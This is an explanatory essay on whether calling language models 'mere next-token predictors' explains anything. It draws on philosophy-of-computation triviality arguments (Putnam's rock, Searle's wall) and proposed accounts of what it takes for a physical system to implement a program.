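# When does saying that a language model "merely predicts tokens" explain nothing?

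## What "it only predicts tokens" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People disagree about whether these systems reason, understand what they write or pursue goals, and in these disagreements someone often replies that the model merely predicts tokens. Used this way, the remark is a deflationary claim, meaning a claim that a model lacks some mental capacity because a plainer description covers what it does.

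"It only predicts tokens" is true in at least one sense, but it is much less clear what it rules out. Philosophers of computation faced a similar problem before large language models existed. They asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program, and found that on a loose enough standard, a rock runs every program. On that standard, we learn nothing about an object by learning that it runs a program, and "it predicts tokens" may be similarly uninformative.

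### How a model writes

Text reaches the network in pieces. A program called a tokenizer first cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the cuts need not fall where a grammarian would put them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", while GPT-3's treats the number 940 as one token and 941 as two. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

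$$P(x_i \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

After "To be or not to", a language model might give most of the probability to "be". Strictly speaking, next-token prediction ends with a list of probabilities for possible next tokens, before any text is written. Separate software then picks a token. It can always take the most likely one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be picked. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a network has learned from the samples a selection rule draws from it, because a bland answer may result from the rule.

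The software then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence, repeating this to build up a paragraph. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes a simple chatbot as two loops around the network. The inner loop samples tokens until a reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Without the loops, the network is a function from token sequences to probabilities and does nothing. In many current products, the software also treats some of the output as a command, such as a search query or a piece of code, carries it out, and adds the result to the text that the network processes next.

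The network's output depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. In pretraining, developers start from random weights and feed the network existing text, often trillions of words. At each position the training program checks how much probability the network gave to the token that in fact came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

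With natural logarithms, a token the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. An optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traces the idea of next-token prediction to Claude Shannon's work on the statistics of language around 1950. Pretraining is literally prediction, because somebody has already written the next token and so there is a right answer. When a chatbot later composes a reply, no such token exists, and it uses the probabilities to write new text.

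Pretraining produces a base model, which is poor at conversation. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), gave GPT-2, a small, old base model, the words "who was the president in 1880" and got an invented story about a president who resigned under fire. Further training, called post-training, turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on curated examples of prompts with good responses, which usually keeps the next-token loss and changes only the text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, a second network learns from those rankings to score responses, and the training program adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. This replaces the loss on existing text with a score for a whole response. The most advanced models are also trained to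 write out intermediate steps before answering. All of this training changes the same weights that pretraining set, and Lin warns against picturing post-training as a removable filter over an untouched core.

### Four readings

Someone who says that a model only predicts tokens may be describing its *output*, which at each step is a probability distribution over the next token. This is true of both GPT-2 and the newest chatbots, before and after post-training, regardless of what happens inside them.

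The same words can also describe a model's *training history*, meaning that its weights were adjusted to predict existing text. This is a complete account of how a base model was trained, but it leaves out a chatbot's post-training.

The phrase can also be a claim about *mechanism*, that the network turns input into output by a crude statistical procedure, something like a tally of which words tend to follow which. Nobody can establish that from the output format, and it may be true of some networks but not others, or of one network only on some prompts. Even careful writers blur this point. Lin calls next-token prediction a correct description "at the mechanistic level", but it describes only the input and output, not the steps between them.

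Finally, a speaker may mean that prediction is the system's function or its goal. A thing can have a function without having a goal. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that a model's function changes with further training. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that the philosopher Leonard Dung counts accurate text prediction among the objectives that language models pursue. On that view, "it predicts tokens" would ascribe a goal to the model, which is hardly what most people who use the phrase intend.

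An argument on a magazine's website shows how easily a speaker moves from one reading of the claim to another. In 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Piper answered that this is false of ChatGPT and its competitors, because instruction tuning and reinforcement learning have turned them into something else. A reader replied under the article that Harper was right, because all language models are next-token predictors at every stage. The reader added that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution, that nearly all the information comes from the base model, and that the impression of talking to a mind is an illusion that companies pay for.

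The reader's first point is about the output, where the claim holds, and the remark about the base model is about training history. But Harper's "not by thinking" is a claim about mechanism, or how the words are produced, and neither of the reader's facts bears on that. Piper's rebuttal has a similar weakness. Post-training makes the slogan incomplete as an account of training history, but the slogan still describes the output correctly, which is why the reader could call it an objective fact and feel that the matter was closed.

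### An engineering fact and a parrot

The best-known defence of the phrase is more careful than the way people use it. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) considers the objection that a model which solves unfamiliar reasoning problems must be doing more than "just" next-token prediction, and replies that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does." Shanahan says that the model is modelling an unimaginably complex distribution, not cutting and pasting fragments of its training text, and finds it remarkable that prediction is enough to solve such problems at all.

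The paper urges caution in using words like "knows" and "believes" for language models. If a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan thinks it has answered a question about which words are likely to follow in the public body of text. To conclude that the model has no beliefs, Shanahan adds the premise that belief requires some way of checking one's words against the outside world and revising them accordingly, which a bare network lacks. The conclusion depends mostly on this premise, so Shanahan's reluctance to speak of belief fades as systems gain images, web access, code execution and bodies.

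Shanahan was less sure about reasoning. Whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on what its premises are about, so a model's lack of contact with the world is no objection there. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. Shanahan wrote that the only way to fully trust a bare model's arguments would be to reverse engineer it and find a mechanism whose causal structure mirrors the logic. The engineering fact that the model predicts tokens therefore can't settle whether its reasoning is trustworthy. In the 2024 note, Shanahan rejects the reductionist interpretation outright and regrets writing that tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction rather than "cast as" it. The earlier paper does overreach in one sentence, which claims that a bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. That claim covers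 every possible mechanism, and only the premise that the model is isolated from the world could support it.

"Stochastic parrot" often appears alongside "next-token predictor", but it means something different. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) start from the view that language pairs form with meaning, and training text contains only the form. Human speakers also share common ground with their listeners and intend to convey something. A language model, they argue, has no such intent, so readers supply the coherence they find in its output. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that being a next-token predictor does not obviously entail being a stochastic parrot, or vice versa. A system that predicts words might in principle use them meaningfully, and actual parrots copy sounds without predicting words.

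The famous definition also claims that a model works by haphazardly stitching together forms it has seen in its training data. That claim now looks weak. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. The definition's claim about meaning could still be true. That depends largely on whether patterns of use among words can amount to meaning, and no fact about token prediction settles that question.

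### The redescription fallacy and the confusion of levels

In 2024, Millière and Buckner used the term "redescription fallacy" for arguing that a system cannot model a cognitive capacity simply because its operations can also be explained in less abstract, more deflationary terms. By that logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not produce thought because it is a collection of firing neurons. Their 2026 version is narrower. It describes someone who starts from the fact that pretraining minimises next-token error, infers that a model only predicts tokens, and concludes that it cannot reason. They say that such a person ignores post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

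The older wording seems more useful because it also covers the output reading and says when the argument is not a fallacy. The argument is good if the critic can show that a system of the kind described is incapable of the thing in question. Some arguments do show this kind of limit. For example, complexity theory gives provable limits on what networks with the transformer architecture, the design behind most language models, can compute under given constraints. A critic who relies on a result like that is arguing from something more specific than "it only predicts tokens". Exposing the fallacy also does little to help the other side, because removing one reason for denying that models reason does not show that they do.

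Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares language models with people. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, and gave them brains that, according to the theory of predictive coding, learn by predicting the next sensory input and correcting the error. Yet a person doing a sum is carrying the one, not thinking about sex or predicting sensations. In this comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding. Alexander argues that it confuses levels of optimisation to conclude from the training process that nothing but prediction happens inside the model.

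Alexander also cites research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is literally next-token prediction, since a line break is a token. The researchers found that the network represents quantities such as its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the curves to compare them. This method would be hard to guess from the task, and it is very different from tallying which tokens tend to follow which.

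The argument succeeds in showing that we can't infer a system's mechanism from its training history. The example of evolution is enough to show this, even if predictive coding turns out to be a poor theory of the brain. But Alexander also says that the structures training creates look, in humans and AIs alike, like good, normal thinking. The comparison doesn't support that claim. If an objective leaves the mechanism open, the mechanism could be disappointing or impressive. The finding about line breaks shows an intricate procedure for counting characters, but it does not establish that the model thinks.

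### Marr's three levels

Alexander's levels are stages in a history, whereas those of the neuroscientist David Marr are ways of describing a single system. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures the system uses to approach that solution, and the implementation level describes how a physical system, or here a network's weights and units, implements them. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it does arithmetic, which is why the order of the items doesn't affect the total. Whether it adds in decimal or binary belongs to the algorithmic level, and whether it uses gears or chips belongs to the implementation level.

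Ku and colleagues place next-token prediction at Marr's computational level. A description at that level doesn't specify the algorithm, just as knowing that the register adds doesn't explain how it adds. Marr's label is confusing, because a computational description ordinarily means an account of the procedure a system carries out over states or symbols, and that belongs to his algorithmic level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) avoids this confusion by calling Marr's top level "behavioural".

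One can apply the three levels to a trained network or to the process that trained it, and the answers differ. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, applied them to the learning process, so they placed the learning algorithm at the algorithmic level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that researchers can now also study the representations and algorithms of the trained model itself. "It adjusts its weights to lower the loss on the next token" is an algorithmic description of training. Readers can easily mistake this for an algorithmic description of the chatbot, whose weights do not change while it answers a question.

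### A test for emptiness

A description is explanatorily empty, in a given dispute, when it fits every outcome in dispute, so that accepting it favours none of the rival hypotheses. The test is short: name two rival hypotheses and ask whether the description makes either one more likely. Suppose a chatbot correctly adds two eight-digit numbers. One person thinks that the network carries out a general procedure for addition (call this H₁). Another thinks that it pieces the answer together from sums it has memorised (H₂). Somebody now offers the description D, "it only predicts tokens". Bayes' rule gives the effect of accepting D on the odds between them:

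$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

If D describes the output, it is certain under both hypotheses, so the middle fraction equals one and the odds don't change. If D describes the mechanism, it has substantial content, but it comes close to restating H₂ and needs its own evidence. The slogan persuades when people combine the certainty of the output reading with the content of the mechanism reading.

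Whether "it only predicts tokens" explains anything depends on the question. It can explain why the bare sampling loop cannot go back and change a word it has already produced, since every new token goes on the end. Grzankowski and colleagues give a case where it explains nothing, comparing a hypothetical model trained to answer questions about baseball with another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that cannot explain why only the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. Adding what text each model learned from would explain a good deal.

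Piper unintentionally gives another example. A chatbot asked for text that is very surprising in its context produces it, and Piper wonders how a machine that can only produce the likeliest next token could do so. A defender of the slogan can correctly answer that surprising text is the likely continuation of such a request, but the same answer would have been available if the chatbot had written something dull. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how model-written text varies with experimental conditions, addresses the same objection, that patterned output from a next-token predictor is unsurprising. It replies that the description of the mechanism does not give the results in advance.

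"It reasons" has to pass the same test. If the phrase means only that the output has the form of a worked argument, it fits both the chatbot that adds by a general procedure and the one that assembles memorised sums, so it is as empty in that dispute as "it predicts tokens". If it means that the network applies the same rule whatever the numbers are, it favours the general procedure, and whoever asserts it needs evidence about what the network does with numbers it has not seen before. Hilary Putnam's argument about the rock threatens claims like "it runs the standard algorithm for addition", even though their specificity makes them sound safer than the other two.

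## How a rock can be said to run any program

A program is an abstract set of states with rules for moving from one to the next. Philosophers call the relation between a program and the physical object that runs it implementation. On the simplest account, an object runs a program if someone can pair the object's physical states, such as the voltages in a silicon chip, with the program's states so that the transitions match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces this idea to papers that Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s and calls it the simple mapping account, a name Peter Godfrey-Smith later gave it.

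Let f be the mapping, the rule that pairs physical states with program states. The object runs the program over a stretch of time if, for every physical state p that it enters in that time,

$$\text{if } f(p) = P \text{ and the program goes from } P \text{ to } Q, \text{ then } p \text{ leads to some } q \text{ with } f(q) = Q$$

The mapping may send many physical states to one program state, and in ordinary computers it has to. The voltage in a memory cell is never exactly the same twice, so engineers count one range of voltages as 1 and another as 0. The choice of labels is a convention. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) collects other writers' examples of unusual physical systems that could compute under such a mapping. Ned Block described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn imagined pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine, the idealised computer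 of mathematical logic. This freedom in choosing materials attracted people who thought of the mind as a program, because it meant a brain and a silicon chip could run the same program with no materials in common.

A rock warming in the morning sun can also be said to run a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a device that flips between 0 and 1 at every step. If we label the temperatures T and T+2 as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1, then the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1 as it warms from T to T+3, so it has run the device's program. In 1988, Putnam gave a general method that also works for a rock at a steady temperature.

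### Putnam's construction

The method is in an appendix to Putnam's book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996) quotes the appendix at length in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The method concerns finite-state automata, which are machines with a fixed, finite number of states and a table listing which state follows which. Putnam starts with automata that take no input, so the table and the starting state determine everything the machine will do. His example has two states, A and B, which alternate, so in seven steps the machine passes through A B A B A B A.

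At each instant between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is in some maximal state, Putnam's term for a total physical state that specifies the rock's make-up in perfect detail. We can collect all the maximal states that the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01, and call the collection s₁. Doing the same for each of the next six minutes gives us s₂ to s₇. The rock goes through these seven states in order because we defined them that way. We can then define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", and check each transition against the automaton's table.

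| Minute beginning | Rock's state | Counts as | Automaton's next state | Rock's next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | B | s₂, which counts as B |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | A | s₃, which counts as A |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | B | s₄, which counts as B |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | A | s₅, which counts as A |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | B | s₆, which counts as B |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | A | s₇, which counts as A |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | (the run ends) | (the run ends) |

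All six transitions match. On the simple mapping account, the rock ran the automaton.

The same method works for more complex machines. Suppose an automaton cycles through three states, P Q R P Q R P. If we define P as "s₁ or s₄ or s₇", Q as "s₂ or s₅", and R as "s₃ or s₆", then the rock also ran this automaton in the same seven minutes. For a machine that takes a million steps, we can divide the seven minutes into a million intervals.

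Some readers object that Putnam cheats by using states that vary with time. Chalmers thinks they misread the proof, since s₁ is a fixed collection of physical configurations and Putnam uses the clock only to pick it out. Similarly, "everyone who was in the room at noon" picks out a group of people who are still the same group at one o'clock.

It seems more suspicious that the proof uses only one fact about the rock, which is that its state is different in each of the seven minutes. Everything else comes from the automaton's table, which whoever builds the mapping has to consult first. Neither the rock nor the automaton helps us predict the other. After 12:07 the rock will be in some new state, s₈, and nobody can say whether s₈ counts as A or B without looking up what the automaton does next.

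### What the proof assumes

The rock's states have to differ, or the labels would clash. If at 12:03 the rock returned to its maximal state from 12:00, that state would belong to both s₁ and s₄, and would count as both A and B. Putnam excludes this with a principle of noncyclical behaviour, which holds that an ordinary physical system is in different maximal states at different times. He argues that ordinary objects are open to their surroundings, so electromagnetic and gravitational signals from some natural clock constantly reach them and change them slightly. Chalmers points out that signals from several sources might cancel out and let an object return to an earlier state, but he accepts the principle anyway. Even a proof restricted to objects that never repeat a state would be a strong result.

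Putnam also assumes a principle of continuity, that electromagnetic and gravitational fields vary without jumps. The matching in the table doesn't need this assumption, but Putnam also wanted to show that the rock's being in A *causes* it to go into B. He argued that a mathematically omniscient being could work out the rock's whole course from its being in A at a given moment and the conditions at its boundary then and later. This is the weakest part of the proof, because the later conditions include whatever the surroundings do to the rock during the next minute, and A alone was supposed to bring about B.

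An automaton without inputs is also a poor model of most things that people want to explain, since word processors and minds both respond to inputs. Putnam knew that the proof did not automatically extend to automata with inputs and outputs. Shagrir (2022) explains in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that the outcome depends on what counts as an input. If anything can be an input so long as it has the right place in the automaton's table, then inputs and outputs are just more states to label, and the rock runs these automata too. But if an input has to be something physically specific, such as a key press, then a rock without keys doesn't run the automaton. This leaves the weaker result that an object runs every automaton that gives the same outputs as the object for the same inputs, and there are infinitely many of those.

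This weaker result is more troubling for disputes about language models than the result about the rock. A pocket calculator shows 42 when someone types 27 + 15. One program gets this answer by adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens, and another looks up the pair of numbers in a stored list. Both have the right input and output, so on the simple mapping account the calculator ran both. Likewise, on this account, neither side in the dispute over how a chatbot adds two eight-digit numbers could be wrong about which program the chatbot ran.

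### A pail of water and a wall

Putnam gave the first rigorous argument of this kind, but the idea was older. In the 1970s the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss gave the example of a pail of water sitting in the sun, and William Lycan put it into print in 1981. The water is full of microscopic activity, and Lycan asks whether there is so much of it that the water could, "simply by chance", run a human program for a moment. If so, anyone who holds that having a mind means running the right program would have to say that the pail briefly had a mind.

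This is only a question with a suggested answer, and the words "by chance" make it a different kind of argument from Putnam's. If the pail needs luck to match a human program, then most pails at most times do not match it, and finding one that did would reveal something remarkable about that pail. Such a coincidence would be a problem for a theory of mind, but it would not make the claim that an object runs a program empty. Putnam's rock needs no luck, because the labels are chosen to fit whatever the rock does. Shagrir describes the pail as running the program under a suitable categorisation of its states, which is closer to Putnam's argument, and only in that form is the pail an early version of it.

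In a 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, John Searle said that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. By this reasoning, a big enough wall would run any program, including any that a brain runs. Searle gave no proof, and introduced the wall with a weaker general claim, that for any program there is "some" sufficiently complex object that runs it under some description. An ordinary computer is enough to make that true. In the 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle changed "some" to "any", which the wall example requires.

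Jack Copeland supplied the missing proof in 1996 to criticise the idea of implementation behind it. As Shagrir reports, Copeland showed that if an object has enough distinguishable parts, they can be labelled so that it carries out any algorithm you like. This works because the labelling allows a register, a slot in memory that holds a value, to be in one part of the wall at one moment and in another part at the next. Copeland's result therefore covers programs with a structured memory, whereas Putnam treats each state of the rock as an undivided whole. Neither proof shows that anyone could type on the wall. If a keystroke has to be a physical key going down, the wall can at most match the sequence of states in some session of Wordstar.

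Searle did not rely much on the wall example, and thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the conclusion that everything runs every program. He thought the deeper problem was that something is a symbol or a computational state only relative to an observer who treats it as one, just as a chair-shaped object functions as a chair only for people who use it that way. This claim needs its own argument. Someone has to choose how to map the object's states to the program's, but once that mapping is fixed, whether their transitions match is a fact about the object. Searle comes close to granting this when he allows that we could discover a pattern in a brain with the same structure as a running text editor, which would hardly be a discovery if every large wall contained one.

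### From matching to emptiness

Arguments like Putnam's are called triviality arguments, and they have two steps. As Shagrir lays out the first step, the premises are that every physical object can be matched with every automaton, and that an object runs any automaton it can be matched with. The conclusion is that every object runs every automaton, a view known as unlimited pancomputationalism. "Every" is slightly too strong, since Putnam's proof covers only open systems and finite-state automata, and Searle's argument requires a big wall. But these restrictions don't distinguish laptops from rocks, because both qualify.

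The second step is to infer that if everything runs every program, saying that a system runs a program tells us nothing about its nature. *Why everything doesn't realize every computation*, a reply to Putnam, spells out this implication of his view. Such a description would explain nothing in a dispute about how an object works, because it would be true whichever side was right.

If even a rock ran every program, computer science would lose many of its explanations. Shagrir mentions the problem of placing n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that no queen attacks another. Backtracking search takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, while other algorithms take only polynomial time. If one laptop finishes long before another, we would ordinarily explain this by saying that it runs the faster algorithm. That can't explain the difference if both laptops, like the rock, run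 both algorithms.

A few philosophers accept the first step but not the second. They argue that the rock needs a new set of labels for each program, and that a claim made with one set held fixed can still be false. Most critics instead attack the first step, particularly the premise that matching a program is enough to run it.

### What it meant for theories of mind

Putnam had helped to found computational functionalism, the view that the argument threatened. Computational functionalists hold that a mental state such as pain is defined by its role, meaning its causes and effects, and that a program can specify this role. A creature with a very different body from ours could then also be in pain, as long as it ran the right program. Putnam had written in 1967 that "everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some description", and apparently did not see this as a problem. The 1988 argument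 implied that everything is also *every* automaton. If running the right program is enough for having a mind, and a rock runs every program, then the rock has a mind. Putnam and Searle both found this conclusion absurd and took it as a reason to reject the theory.

This objection needs only the first step of the triviality argument. It threatens people who make the more modest claim that the brain's processes are computational, without saying that computation is enough for a mind. They don't have to accept that a rock thinks, but their claim may be true for an uninteresting reason. Searle wanted to know whether brains compute in the way that hearts pump blood, as a fact that someone could discover. Saying that the brain is a computer in the same sense as the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas would not answer his question.

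A functionalist could avoid the conclusion that a rock thinks by requiring physically specific inputs and outputs, since a rock does not talk or flinch. Shagrir notes that this would turn functionalism into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just behaving in certain ways. Any two systems that behave alike would run the same programs, whatever went on inside them, but functionalists had introduced inner states so that what goes on inside would matter. To keep that difference from behaviourism, they need a stricter account of implementation. Chalmers proposes one in which implementation also depends on what the object would have done in other circumstances.

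## Proposed limits on what counts as running a program

Chalmers replied to Putnam that a process that multiplies has to match the program on every input it might have received, including the ones nobody tried. A pocket calculator that shows 9 for 3 × 3 would have shown 20 if someone had typed 4 × 5. The labels on Putnam's rock cover only what it did during seven minutes of one day, not what it would have done if anything had been different. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) still presents this as the natural reply to Putnam.

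Under the counterfactual requirement, a system runs a program only if it would also have followed the program from other states and inputs. Other philosophers have added further requirements, and a few have argued that the loose standard is harmless.

### What the rock would have done

On the simple mapping account, an object only has to match the program in the states it actually enters. Chalmers replaces this with a condition on every line of the program's table. With f again as the mapping from physical states to program states, the condition for each transition from P to Q is:

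$$\text{if the object were in any } p \text{ with } f(p) = P, \text{ it would go into some } q \text{ with } f(q) = Q$$

The rock went from A to B at 12:01 only because its surroundings happened to push it that way. The outside influences that keep it from ever repeating a state also make its transitions unreliable. With slightly different radiation at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state that has no label.

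Most programs also have states that a particular run never reaches. Suppose the automaton's table also includes transitions from C to D and from D back to C. The rock's run contained no C, so Putnam's method assigns C no physical state, and there is no answer to what the rock would do from C. Putnam matched the rock to a trace, the record of one run, but a program also specifies what would happen in other runs.

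Putnam had anticipated a complaint about counterfactuals. In David Lewis's analysis, whether a counterfactual is true depends on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and Putnam found similarity vaguer than the notion it was meant to clarify. Chalmers answers that the condition doesn't depend on similarity. It requires only that the transition be lawful, so that it happens however the object came to be in the state, just as two masses attract each other whatever else is going on.

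The drawback is that one run can never show which program an object ran. Someone who has watched a chatbot add two numbers correctly needs to see many more sums, or know something about the mechanism, to identify the program.

### A clock and a dial

For some years, many philosophers thought that the counterfactual requirement ruled out counting a rock as running a program. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, recalls that Chalmers initially thought so too, but in the 1996 paper Chalmers found a way around the requirement for automata without inputs.

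The object needs two extra components. One is a clock, which reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. The other is a dial, which stays at whatever setting it is given. Take the automaton in which A and B alternate, and so do C and D. We can label the object's states like this:

| Dial setting | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
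| 1 | A | B | A | B |
| 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial is at 1, the object goes through A B A B, and if it had been at 2, the object would have gone through C D C D. The clock is reliable, so these transitions would happen in other circumstances too, and every line of the automaton's table now has a physical counterpart. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. Clocks and dials are easy to find. Chalmers suggests patterns of radioactive decay for the clock and marks on a rock for the dial, and Sprevak points out that we could put a wristwatch inside the object.

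Chalmers attributes this result to the use of automata without inputs. Such an automaton can only follow a fixed sequence of states until it starts to repeat, and a clock already has that much structure. A wind-up toy might go through the same sequence of states as a person, but it could not have done anything else.

Adding inputs rules out a simple clock, because it ticks on regardless of which key someone presses. But an object could also keep a record of its inputs, so that each possible sequence of key presses leaves it in a different state. We can then work out which state the program would reach after each sequence and label the matching record with that state. This makes the transitions come out right for every sequence, including the ones nobody types. Any object with a dial, such a record and the right outputs for every input therefore runs *every* automaton with those inputs and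 outputs.

Chalmers illustrates this with two machines that always output zero. The first does nothing else, while the second checks whether its input number is prime before outputting zero either way. If we attach a recorder and a dial to the first machine, it also runs the second machine's program. Chalmers calls this result quite counterintuitive but accepts it. So even if a calculator behaved correctly on every possible input, we could not tell from that whether it carries the one or looks up its answers.

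### States with separate parts

To tell such machines apart, Chalmers changed the kind of automaton. A state of a finite-state automaton is a bare label with nothing inside it. A combinatorial state automaton has states made up of several parts:

$$[S^1, S^2, \dots, S^n]$$

Suppose a program is described as a set of parts and a table of rules. Each part can take a limited number of values, and the table gives each part's next value from the current values of the parts and the input. An object runs such a program only if each part corresponds to a separate physical region and the regions affect one another as the table specifies, including how they would do so for combinations of values that never occur.

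Suppose the program for the calculator that added 27 and 15 has separate parts for the units digit, the carried digit and the tens digit. Adding 7 and 5 gives 12, so the units part holds 2 and the carry part holds 1, which makes the tens digit 4. If the calculator runs this program, some region of it holds the carry, and setting that region to 0 would have changed the answer from 42 to 32. A calculator that looks up stored answers has no such region, although it shows the same digits on the same inputs.

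Keeping a record of inputs no longer helps. A region that records only its own history cannot respond correctly when someone changes its neighbours, so every region would also have to record the state of every other region. With three regions, the records would triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the object would soon be larger than the known universe.

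On Chalmers's account, an object can run more than one program. Everything runs the trivial program that has a single state, and a laptop runs several programs at once. This is not a problem as long as only a small fraction of objects run any given complex program. Chalmers admits that an impossibly large object with ever-growing records would satisfy his account, although he thinks it should not count as running the program. One repair he suggests is to require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

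Sprevak attacks the requirement for separate regions, on which the proposal now depends almost entirely. Without that requirement, we could replace any state with several parts by a single label. For example, if the parts have the values 3, 1 and 2, we can write the state as 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and recover all three values from 600. As Chalmers recognises, the new automaton would then differ from the old kind only in notation.

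Yet computers do not always keep their parts in separate places. Signals can share a region if they have different frequencies, as in radio. Early computers stored data as pulses in a single tube of mercury and distinguished them by timing. Chalmers mentions virtual memory, where a value may move around the machine while a program runs. Neural networks raise the same difficulty. In Anthropic's study of line breaks, the model represented each position in a line as a point on a curve, with no unit dedicated to it.

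Sprevak also argues that requiring separate regions does not stop a rock from counting as running a program. We can pick several adjacent regions of a rock. Each is an open physical system, so by Putnam's method it runs whatever automaton we like. We can also label whatever crosses the borders so that each region receives the inputs the program requires. Together, the regions then go through the states of an automaton with several parts.

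This shows less than Sprevak wants because it fits only one run, and Chalmers also requires the regions to respond correctly in combinations that did not occur. Sprevak writes that adding this is "not hard" but does not give the construction, and this is the step that made the records grow enormously. The complaint about shared regions is harder to answer. Parts of a program do seem to need independent physical counterparts, but nobody has a general account of what independence is if it isn't separation in space.

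Chalmers's translation also loses generality. A Turing machine has a control unit that acts on a tape of data, and computer scientists treat the division between them as part of how the machine works. The translation puts both into one long list of parts. Sprevak argues that this removes a feature that distinguishes one method of computing from another.

### Do unused possibilities matter?

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, grants that a rock matches only a trace but argues that a trace is enough. The argument, which is about conscious experience, supposes that a robot looks at a red square, reports its colour, and has an experience of red because of the program it runs. While the robot's input stays the same, the program takes one path and leaves many branches unused. Bishop then deletes the unused branches one by one until only the path taken remains. The robot now goes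 through a fixed sequence of states, like clockwork, and Putnam's method can match those states to a rock's.

We never changed anything that was happening in the robot. So if the clockwork robot has no experience, the experience must have faded at some point because we removed a piece of program that was not running. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that if the first robot has experiences, then so does any open physical system. He takes this to refute the view that a program can explain experience.

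Chalmers objected that the clockwork robot, unlike the original, is not sensitive to its input. Bishop replies that if a camera fault froze the stored image at a red square, the original robot would also report red whatever was in front of it, and its experience would surely not change. But the fault leaves the program intact. If the stored image had been green, the robot would have reported green. The robot no longer responds to what is in front of it, but it keeps every transition that Chalmers cares about, so the fault is not equivalent to deleting transitions.

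The deletions are a real puzzle for anyone who thinks that running a program is enough for experience. Chalmers acknowledges that a similar argument, made by Tim Maudlin in 1989, needs separate treatment. Whether unused possibilities affect *which program* a system runs is a separate question. The clockwork robot says "red" whatever its input, while the original says it because the input is red. An explanation of the report has to include this difference, which lies entirely in what the two would have said if the input had been different.

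### Natural states

The states of the rock that Putnam grouped together as A have nothing in common apart from the label. Rescorla reports in *A Theory of Computational Implementation* that Peter Godfrey-Smith, Copeland and Matthias Scheutz would exclude such groupings. They require the mapping to pair the program's states with natural physical states rather than gerrymandered ones. The rock fails this requirement, and so does the lazy machine with its recorder, because only the program we wanted to find unites the records under one label.

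It is hard to say what makes a physical state natural. In 1996 Chalmers set the idea aside because he doubted that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could provide the needed limit, though by 2012 he tentatively saw something attractive in it. Useful physical states are often mixed collections. For example, Sprevak notes that a single state of an ordinary computer may consist of different electrical signals in different components at different places.

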